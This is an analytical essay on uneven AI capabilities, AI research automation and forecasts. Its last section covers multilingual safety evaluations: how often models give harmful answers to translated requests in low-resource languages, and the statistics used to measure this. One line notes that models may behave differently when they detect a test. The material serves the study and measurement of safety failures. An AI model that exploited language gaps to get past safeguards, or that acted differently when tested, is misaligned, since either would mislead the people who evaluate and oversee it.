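The missing-reward explanation predicts that models will do worse on fuzzy tasks even in subjects with plenty of text. FrontierScience, a set of expert-written questions, allows this comparison within physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) describes its two parts: 100 olympiad-style questions with short answers, and 60 research tasks, such as explaining how a change to a molecule affects its electronic structure. An AI judge marks each research task out of ten using a guide. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad questions and 25% on the research tasks.

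Some of that difference comes from the scoring. A research answer counts as correct only if it earns at least seven points, so a model that earned six on every task would score zero. If each task had ten independent one-point items, a model that earned each item 54% of the time would pass about 25% of the tasks. On that rough assumption, the gap in underlying performance is closer to 77% versus 54% than to 77% versus 25%. The research tasks also take more steps and cover narrower topics, about which less has been written. Difficulty, scarce text and the lack of a reward signal could each explain part of the remaining gap.

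Paid freelance work is harder for a program to grade. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges find the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

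Although GPT-6 Astra succeeded at research-level mathematics, it matched the professional on only about one freelance project in five. That contrast fits the missing-reward explanation. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months fits it less well, because no program can mark these projects as a whole. Developers may have found parts of the projects that a program can check, or used a reward learned from human judgements, as Yin and colleagues did in their experiment.

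Forecasting separates text from answers in another way, because nobody has written down what will happen next month, but a forecast is trivial to mark once the outcome is known. Developers can also use settled questions as practice tasks, provided the model has not read about the outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but had been 20 points a year before that. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines.

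The long wait for correct answers has evidently not stopped models from catching up with professionals. But these comparisons cannot show how much of the gain came from practice on questions with known answers and how much came from improvements in search and reasoning over the same period.

### How long a task can be

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, because each test has its own mix of easy and hard questions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, uses task length as a common scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends the method from software to other kinds of work by fitting this curve to published scores:

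p = c + (1 − c) × σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the model's time horizon, and c is the chance of guessing a multiple-choice answer correctly. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function. With no guessing and METR's typical β of 0.6, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes would complete 77% of tasks that take people 25 minutes and 23% of tasks that take them 400 minutes.

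In the first half of 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in scientific questions, mathematics contests and software, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. METR puts the lag at about two years, which fits these figures, since a fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, or about 23 months at four months per doubling. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

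Ease of checking cannot explain why computer use was so far behind. Everything in the comparison except self-driving came from benchmarks, and METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score. Scarce data is a more plausible cause, since people rarely record how they click through a task, although METR did not measure how much data was available. Clumsy tools may also have contributed. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Inaccurate clicks can hardly explain the equally short horizon on WebArena, though, because models can read a web page's contents as text there.

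Almost every test in the comparison had answers that were easy to check, so it provides little evidence about work that is hard to check. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. Developers can also train on anything that is easy to score, so the domains with benchmarks may be improving fastest.

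Time horizons do not suit every domain, either. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that decline puts its time horizon above 1,000 minutes of video, which mostly shows that a longer video does not make a question much harder.

The estimates are imprecise even in software, where the data are best. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Differences of a few tens of per cent between domains would therefore be uninformative, but a fiftyfold difference is too large to dismiss as noise. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

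### A general factor and large gaps

A model that is better than its rivals at one kind of work is usually better at others too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI notes that comparing old models with new ones inflates these correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

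Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for what these rankings have in common. It uses principal component analysis, which first finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. This first component captured about half the variation and gave every listed benchmark a similar positive weight, so it works as a measure of general capability. A second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they were good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models scored highest, which explains the title.

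A strong general factor may seem to contradict everything above about uneven capability, but it concerns a different comparison. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" for correlations between abilities, not for the number of abilities someone has. A simple version of the model behind the factor is

sᵢⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼgᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on test j and gᵢ is the model's general capability. The term aⱼ is the average score on the test, bⱼ is how strongly general capability affects it, and eᵢⱼ is everything else. The analysis subtracts each test's average before it begins, so any difference between tests that all models share disappears.

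Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a mathematics test and 20%, 35% and 50% on a visual one. A single factor would explain all the variation between the models, even though each scores 40 points lower on the visual test. The jaggedness index compares tasks within one model, so it could capture the whole gap. METR found a similar pattern, with models far behind on computer use compared with software but improving at about the same rate on both.

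The factor also does not explain why scores rise together, and Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it would also help in data-poor domains. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay for data and training in all of them at once. Data-poor domains would then improve only once someone had a reason to invest in them. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agents that write code did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

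Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for, to see whether its scores still follow general capability. Tests in esoteric programming languages come close, because these languages have almost no commercial use. Sharma and colleagues list their six agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from popular Python projects. The agents' rankings on that test and on the esoteric languages have a correlation of 0.6, not far below Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks in different categories.

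The gaps between the agents change far more than their ranking. The six agents are within 6.6 points of one another on the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified but 88.4 points apart on the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on the Python projects, close to GPT-5.4's 78.2%, but 11.3% on the esoteric languages, where GPT-5.4 scored 99.7%. Six agents are too few to decide between the two worlds. They also ran in three different coding programs, although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about as well in the one Kimi K2.5 used. Still, for these agents, near-equal scores in a data-rich domain were a poor guide to performance in a data-poor one.

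## AI agents in AI research: company records and forecasts

AI research combines data-rich and data-poor work. Researchers writing code for an experiment can draw on an enormous public record and quickly find out whether the code runs. But deciding which experiments deserve a month of a company's computing power takes experience that researchers rarely write down, and they may not learn for months whether they chose well. How soon AI automates the whole job depends partly on how much the data-poor work holds back the rest.

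### The stages of AI research

Economists usually track automation with O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. Its tasks for computer scientists, such as analysing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, are too broad to be much use here. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks down the work of companies that build frontier models in more detail, listing more than 60 tasks in six stages. The taxonomy does not cover how soon researchers get feedback, so the times in the last column are rough.

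| Stage | What it includes | When researchers learn whether the work was good |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Often months later, if at all |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | After someone has built and tested the idea |
| Build | Code and datasets | Within minutes for code with tests, later for datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Within minutes or days |
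| Analyse | Experiments, models, outside work | When another experiment confirms the reading |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Seldom in a measurable way |

Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. A 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction, and a 5 means it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls these ratings subjective. It also warns that AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss what matters.

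The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas, where they saw problems with reasoning, novelty and reliability. Most also predicted that an AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would significantly speed up AI research.

### OpenAI's records

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sorts the output of the company's coding agents into Epoch AI's stages. Use grew in every category between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and kept growing. Technical help and monitoring of training runs also grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output.

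In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main internal channel for technical help, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

In November the company followed up with OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which measures where the agents' performance remains uneven. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

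| Estimated time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

Applied to the figures in the table, with METR's typical slope and the middle of each band as the task length, METR's time-horizon formula gives a 50% horizon of about 40 minutes in March and between 2.3 and 2.8 hours in October. That is a doubling every 3.3 to 4 months, within the range METR found on benchmarks. But both horizons are below the nearly five hours that METR had estimated for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on its own software tasks, though that estimate has a wide margin of error. The comparison is loose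 because the estimates come from different models and methods. It suggests that an assignment from a working researcher is harder for an agent than a benchmark task of the same length, presumably because the researcher specifies it less completely.

### Whether plentiful data explains the order

The amount of public text does not obviously explain why the agents did so much better at monitoring than at serving code. Code is among the most plentiful kinds of training text, while companies mostly keep the logs of their large training runs private. If the amount of public text were all that mattered, the agents should have done better at serving code.

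The explanation might still hold if we counted only data that closely resembles each task. The software that serves OpenAI's models is private, and public code may contain little like it. OpenAI could also have trained its agents on its own records of past runs, which nobody outside the company can count. But with enough such adjustments, the explanation would fit any order.

A missing reward is a poor explanation too, since engineers can measure whether serving code gives correct outputs and how fast it runs. A more plausible explanation is that serving code is harder. It has to be correct, fast and compatible with many other systems, whereas an agent that watches a training run may only have to notice that a curve looks wrong. Monitoring may also be harder than its success rate suggests. Suppose that 75 of 100 checks concern healthy runs, and that an agent calls all of those healthy but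 catches only 5 of the 25 faults. Its success rate is 80% even though it missed 20 faults, so the rate means little without the share of faults caught.

Unaided success on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months. The public text about AI research cannot have grown much in that period, so more likely causes are better training methods, more practice tasks, better tools and changes in what researchers chose to delegate.

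Planning is where scarce data seems most likely to matter, but all three explanations predict the same result there. Published papers describe ideas that worked and rarely mention the ones a team rejected, or why. Feedback is slow and expensive because testing whether an idea works at full scale may require a full-scale run. Planning is also hard for people. An AI company could tell the explanations apart, since it has years of internal discussions and the results of the experiments that followed. If a model got better at ranking new proposals after reading the discussions alone, the problem was a shortage of text. If it improved only after practice at predicting the results, with a reward for correct predictions, the problem was a shortage of feedback.

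### What the records leave out

OpenAI's figures cover only the tasks that researchers delegate to agents, and researchers delegate what they expect an agent to manage. If those expectations change, the success rate can change even when the agents' ability has not. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of routine tasks and 20% of tasks that need judgement. If 90% of delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 74%. If researchers grow more confident and delegate equal numbers of each, it falls to 50%. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI cautions that such changes may have affected its figures. Researchers delegated more high-level and long tasks as the year went on, so the figures may well understate how much the agents improved.

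METR (2026) ran into this problem even with random assignment, in its studies of open-source developers. In early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. In a later round, METR estimated that developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both margins of error include no effect. METR believes AI probably did speed developers up by late 2025, but it could not measure the effect reliably because the effect could be much larger for the people and tasks that dropped out of the experiment.

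Success is also hard to judge. In September OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and reported rates only for tasks where the classifier could find a ground-truth outcome. If one task in five had an unclear outcome, a measured rate of 46% could mean a true rate anywhere from 37% to 57%. The unclear tasks are also unlikely to be a random sample. A suggestion about what to try next usually lacks the clear outcome of a bug fix, so the method leaves out much of the fuzzy work where agents are probably weakest. The classifier may also accept work that only looks finished. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, which makes them hard to compare with the earlier ones.

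Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention, so the unaided success rates are more useful for forecasting than the overall rates.

The small share of planning in the agents' output is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens. A decision to abandon a line of research takes one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can take thousands of lines, so an agent could greatly influence what a team does next and still produce almost no planning text. The low share could also mean that researchers like choosing their own projects. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. A better test would record an agent's recommendation before each decision and later compare it with the researchers' choice.

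### Anthropic's records

Anthropic's own figures mostly concern code. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Code volume may be a poor measure of research, since AI-written code can be longer than necessary and can be for experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before.

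To measure progress at Anthropic from an outside perspective, METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help competitors. Bot Mutiny's summary of the redacted assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

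This estimate relies mainly on a single index that Anthropic computes from many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

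METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, instead of 2 times. The guess is very uncertain, and readers cannot check it against the redacted evidence.

Even if the estimate is right, it concerns tasks that models are already good at. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far it applies to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", and METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

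Staff surveys are a poor substitute for the missing measurements. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to estimate how much AI helps them. The same doubt applies to a survey in OpenAI's November report, which asked researchers what they would sacrifice to keep the agents. The median answer was 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff.

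This uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy depends on knowing how far automation has gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How slow work limits the whole

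Suppose a project consists of several kinds of work, all of them necessary and in fixed proportions. If AI makes each kind faster by some factor, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / Σ (share of the original time / speed-up of that share)

Suppose coding and running experiments take 70% of a project's time, and judging what to try and what the results mean takes the other 30%. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and doesn't change the second, the project takes 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37 of its original time, so it runs 2.7 times as fast. Even if coding and running experiments took no time, the remaining 30% would limit the speed-up to 3.3 times.

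Doubling the speed of judgement cuts the project to 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22 of its original time, a speed-up of 4.5, which is more than any further gain in coding could achieve. If models remain weak at a data-poor part of the work, that part limits how much gains elsewhere can speed up the project. OpenAI likewise expects, in its September report, that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

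The cap assumes that research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and Anthropic's code figures give a reason to doubt that. If coding took half of a researcher's time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding would only double the amount of research. Researchers would then have no use for more than twice as much code, but Anthropic's code output rose eightfold.

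Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses standard economic assumptions to estimate how much an eightfold rise in code output would raise a researcher's overall output. In the simplest case, coding and other work each have a weight of one half and can partly replace each other, so overall output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of eight. Other assumptions give factors from 2.33 to 2.91. The calculation assumes that the new code is as useful and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with its assumptions and conclusion.

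One reader of Kwa's note described a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. If the same is true of Anthropic's researchers, much of the extra code goes into ideas with little promise, and the bottleneck is real. Kwa's figure is also for a researcher's output, and AI progress should rise by less because it also needs compute.

The possible speed-up therefore depends on whether a company can make up for weak judgement by running more experiments. The table compares the fixed-proportions formula with one in which the two kinds of work can partly replace each other. In the second formula, the total speed-up is a^0.7 × b^0.3, where a is the speed-up of coding and experiments and b is the speed-up of judgement.

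| Coding and experiments | Judgement | Total with fixed proportions | Total with partial replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | Unchanged | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 100 times faster | Unchanged | 3.3 | 25 |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 4.5 | 6.2 |
| 10 times faster | 5 times faster | 7.7 | 8.1 |

The two formulas give nearly the same result when AI improves both kinds of work by similar amounts. The more uneven AI's capability, the more a forecast depends on which formula is right, and the results differ most when AI improves one kind of work enormously and the other not at all.

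A simple example shows how replacement might work. Suppose an experienced researcher picks a winning idea one time in five, and an agent does so one time in twenty. The agent needs four times as many experiments for each success. If it can set up and run experiments ten times as fast, it still finds 2.5 times as many winning ideas as the researcher.

This works only if the agent can recognise a success and has enough compute to run four times as many experiments for each one. Recognising a success is easy if the goal is a faster program, but hard if small experiments don't reliably predict what happens in a large model. With the same compute as the researcher, the agent would find only a quarter as many successes, however fast it writes code.

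OpenAI's records contain weak evidence that compute is scarce. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% the following week. Increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the decline, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips. But the new experiments may have been worth much less than the ones they replaced, so the episode does not show how much more progress additional chips would produce.

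### Forecasting models

Forecasting models differ mainly in whether they predict that AI will acquire good research judgement, and in what they predict if it does not. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will far surpass the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, largely because it predicts smaller speed-ups before automation is complete.

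The later stages of this model depend heavily on research taste, meaning the ability to pick good experiments. Research effort R is taste multiplied by the number of experiments. Software efficiency S, the capability that developers get from a given amount of compute, grows at the rate

growth rate of S = R / S^β

where β measures how much harder further improvement becomes as S rises. Now hold compute and the number of experiments constant, and suppose that taste doubles m times whenever S doubles. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(m − β).

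Whether efficiency gains speed up or slow down further progress depends on which exponent is larger, m or β. If m is 0.2 greater than β, a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplies the growth rate by about 1.6, so the next tenfold gain comes sooner. This runaway process needs no additional chips. If m is 0.2 smaller, the same gain multiplies the growth rate by about 0.63, and progress slows unless something else drives it. One forecaster's parameters gave a 38% chance of the runaway case, but many of the simulations without it still reached superintelligence quickly.

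Scarce feedback would appear as a low value of m in this equation. If models can learn taste only from slow and costly experiments, it should improve less than coding does with each gain in efficiency. Researchers could estimate m by asking successive models to predict the results of experiments that have not yet been run. Rapid improvement in these predictions would support the fast scenarios, and a plateau while coding scores kept rising would count against them.

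METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, that extends current rates of growth in compute and algorithmic progress. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most simulations, research output also reaches 300 to 3,000 times its current level by 2035. The model produces these results without assuming that AI has superhuman research taste.

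That output is hard to reconcile with strict bottlenecks. If people still did 1% of the work at today's speed, and that 1% were indispensable, the fixed-proportions formula would cap the speed-up at 100. Exceeding that cap would require a much smaller human share of the work, ways around that share, or a larger human workforce. The forecast would move later if compute growth slowed for a sustained period, or if evidence showed that the last few per cent of the work, which is likely to be data-poor, stays hard to automate while everything else speeds up.

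A July 2026 Epoch AI report, listed among the forecasts in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, finds that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion of progress even after AI research is fully automated. Many experiments cannot begin until earlier ones have finished, and additional researchers get in one another's way or duplicate work. If useful effort grew only with the square root of the number of workers, for example, a million AI researchers would achieve as much as a thousand whose work never overlapped. Good judgement also helps, because researchers who choose experiments well need fewer steps. Companies could test the idea by checking whether teams that run ten times as many agents make noticeably faster progress or only use more computing power.

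All these forecasting models extrapolate from trends, usually in work that is easy to score. Epoch AI made the same criticism when it introduced its taxonomy, and warned forecasters against measuring only what is convenient. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore lose their data just as AI models approach the level of capability they are trying to predict.

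### The case for slower automation

Critics of forecasts of rapid progress argue that success on easily checked tasks shows little about how well agents can do open-ended research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* accepts that agents now make progress on research tasks where success is easy to verify. It bases the claim in its title on two cases of open-ended research. Two cases cannot establish how often agents fail, and a new model may overturn the result, but the cases cover work that benchmarks and OpenAI's success rates largely miss.

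Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan develop a broader version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026. They see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. They think people and organisations will have to change before AI has its full effect, and that this will determine the pace of AI's impact more than capability does.

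Their argument is strongest for effects outside AI companies, because a hospital or a court cannot reorganise itself every time a new model appears. It is weaker for AI research, because the companies that build agents can redesign their own work around them and have a strong incentive to do so. Median daily agent use among OpenAI's researchers, measured at list prices, quadrupled between mid-August and October, though some of that increase came from more expensive models.

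The evidence for the chasm is mixed. OpenAI's success rates mostly cover tasks with verifiable results. The rapid rise in scores on freelance projects, which people have to judge, is evidence that agents are improving quickly in at least some open-ended work. The chasm would be closing if later experiments showed that agents' research proposals succeeded as often as those of experienced researchers. Kapoor and colleagues would have much stronger support if agents' unaided success rate at coding approached 100% while researchers still rejected most of their ideas.

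### OpenAI's target and a wider survey

By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and alignment. The company says it has already met an earlier goal, an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. This claim is compatible with an unaided success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, because an intern can ask for help and someone else defines the task.

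The horizon was roughly two and a half hours in October, having doubled every 3.3 to 4 months since March. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would reach some 50 to 90 hours by March 2028, and agents would then complete half of the assignments that take a person one to two working weeks. This calculation is only an illustration, because it rests on two months of data from one company and on the same selection of tasks as before. A system at that level could take over many well-defined projects. But a longer horizon on delegated assignments would not by itself show that agents can decide what a laboratory should spend a year on, which is a different kind of task.

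The target would look more credible if long tasks needed far less human intervention over the next year, and if OpenAI's success rate stayed high when it included tasks with uncertain outcomes. Gains limited to coding, monitoring and technical help would make it look less credible.

Outside forecasters give much later dates for a broader milestone. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 from experts and 2047 from superforecasters, assuming it happens this century.

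These dates are compatible with a forecast of automated AI research in the early 2030s. A milestone that includes every occupation arrives only when AI masters the last one, which is likely to have few written records and slow feedback, so AI could transform research decades earlier. The gap between the two dates should be short if automated researchers solve the remaining problems within a few years, and long if scarce data and slow feedback persist. The survey's dates should become much earlier if AI systems begin to match experienced professionals in occupations where developers have collected little data and can't grade the work automatically.

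## Safety tests in languages with little training text

Most tests of whether a model will give dangerous help are in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 languages. Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and when they do, they limit it to a few languages with plenty of training text.

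Testers usually translate a set of harmful requests, send each version to a model, and have an AI judge mark the answers as safe or harmful. The result is a harmful-answer rate for each language, which researchers often call the jailbreak success rate. A low rate may mean that the model is cautious, but there are other possible reasons. A model gives harmful help only if the translated request still asks for something harmful, and if the model understands it, can write a useful answer and does not refuse:

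harmful-answer rate = t × u × (1 − r)

The harmful-answer rate is t × u × (1 − r), where t is the share of requests that keep their harmful meaning in translation, u is the share of those that the model can understand and answer usefully, and r is the share of the answerable requests that it refuses. Only r measures caution. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English, where t and u are both 1. In another language, t is 0.9, u is 0.3, and the model refuses only 63% of the requests it could answer. The harmful-answer rate is about 10% in both languages, even though the model is less cautious in the second. Mistakes by the judge can also distort the rate that testers report.

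Early studies found that models gave harmful help far more often in low-resource languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach in which a widely used model's safeguards failed on under 1% of unsafe requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *LSR* (2026), which tested West African languages, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but complied with 45% to 65% in the West African languages. It did worst in Igala, a Nigerian language that barely appears in established language datasets. This fits the explanation that safeguards are weaker where training text is scarce, although the test used only 14 requests.

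### Separating the model, the request and the language

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate the causes of unsafe answers. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, most of them at four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded each answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (a safe refusal), and grades of 4 and 5 counted as safe.

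Their statistical model comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the students are AI models, and the probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function. The table explains the four main terms, with invented values for an example.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
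|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's general robustness | 1.0 |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | −0.5 |
| γ | How much harder the language makes requests in general | 0.3 |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language | 1.0 |

The other two terms are δ, which allows a particular model to be more or less robust in one language than in English, and α, which measures how sharply a request separates robust models from weak ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero. If α is 2 and δ is zero, the model in the example answers safely 95% of the time in English. In the other language, it would answer a request with no specific gap safely 92% of the time, but this request only 60% of the time, a failure that an average over all requests would hide.

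The equation alone cannot separate γ from τ, because making every request in Bengali harder by the same amount has the same effect as making Bengali itself harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 "anchor" requests that behaved similarly in all the languages, and assumed that most other gaps were small. In simulations, this worked well when as many requests were easier outside English as were harder. When half of all requests were harder outside English and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were bad, worse than picking at random. The method is therefore least reliable when a safety problem affects many requests in the same direction.

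Across all ten languages, Claude configurations gave harmful answers to between 2.3% and 4.4% of requests, and Grok configurations to between 5.3% and 28.1%. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the earlier studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. Grok gave harmful answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

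The 22 configurations consist of all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Most are variants of the same few models, and when Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, 6 of 16 did worst in English. On a second benchmark, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, this time including eight from GPT. The pattern seems to depend more on the developer than on the benchmark. A shortage of text cannot explain why a model is least safe in the language with the most text. Zhang and colleagues suggest, but have not confirmed, that companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

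The request-specific gaps fit the scarce-text explanation better. In Javanese, 44% of non-anchor requests had a gap larger than the language's general effect, as did 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Models' answers also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages, so a single-attempt test is less reliable there.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but a few bad translations had large effects. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked. Six of the translations with the largest gaps had severe errors. Such an error can hide a request's harmful purpose, so the model answers what looks like an innocent question and the test counts the answer as a safety failure. Even among 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps, 12 contained ideas that native speakers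 found foreign to their culture or less threatening in it.

The fitted model predicted safety fairly well in a language left out of the fitting. Given one safe and one unsafe result, it rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time, while averages of past results in each language did no better than chance. It was less useful for a new family of AI models, where a simple table of averages for each request and language did slightly better. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, applied the same kind of statistics to eight safety benchmarks and 192 AI models, partly because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

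### When the judge misses harmful answers

All these rates depend on the judge. If H is the true share of harmful answers, s is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f is the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the test reports

reported rate = sH + f(1 − H)

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are harmful in English and 20% in another language. The judge catches 95% of harmful answers in English but only 50% in the other language, and it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers in both.

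English: 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14%

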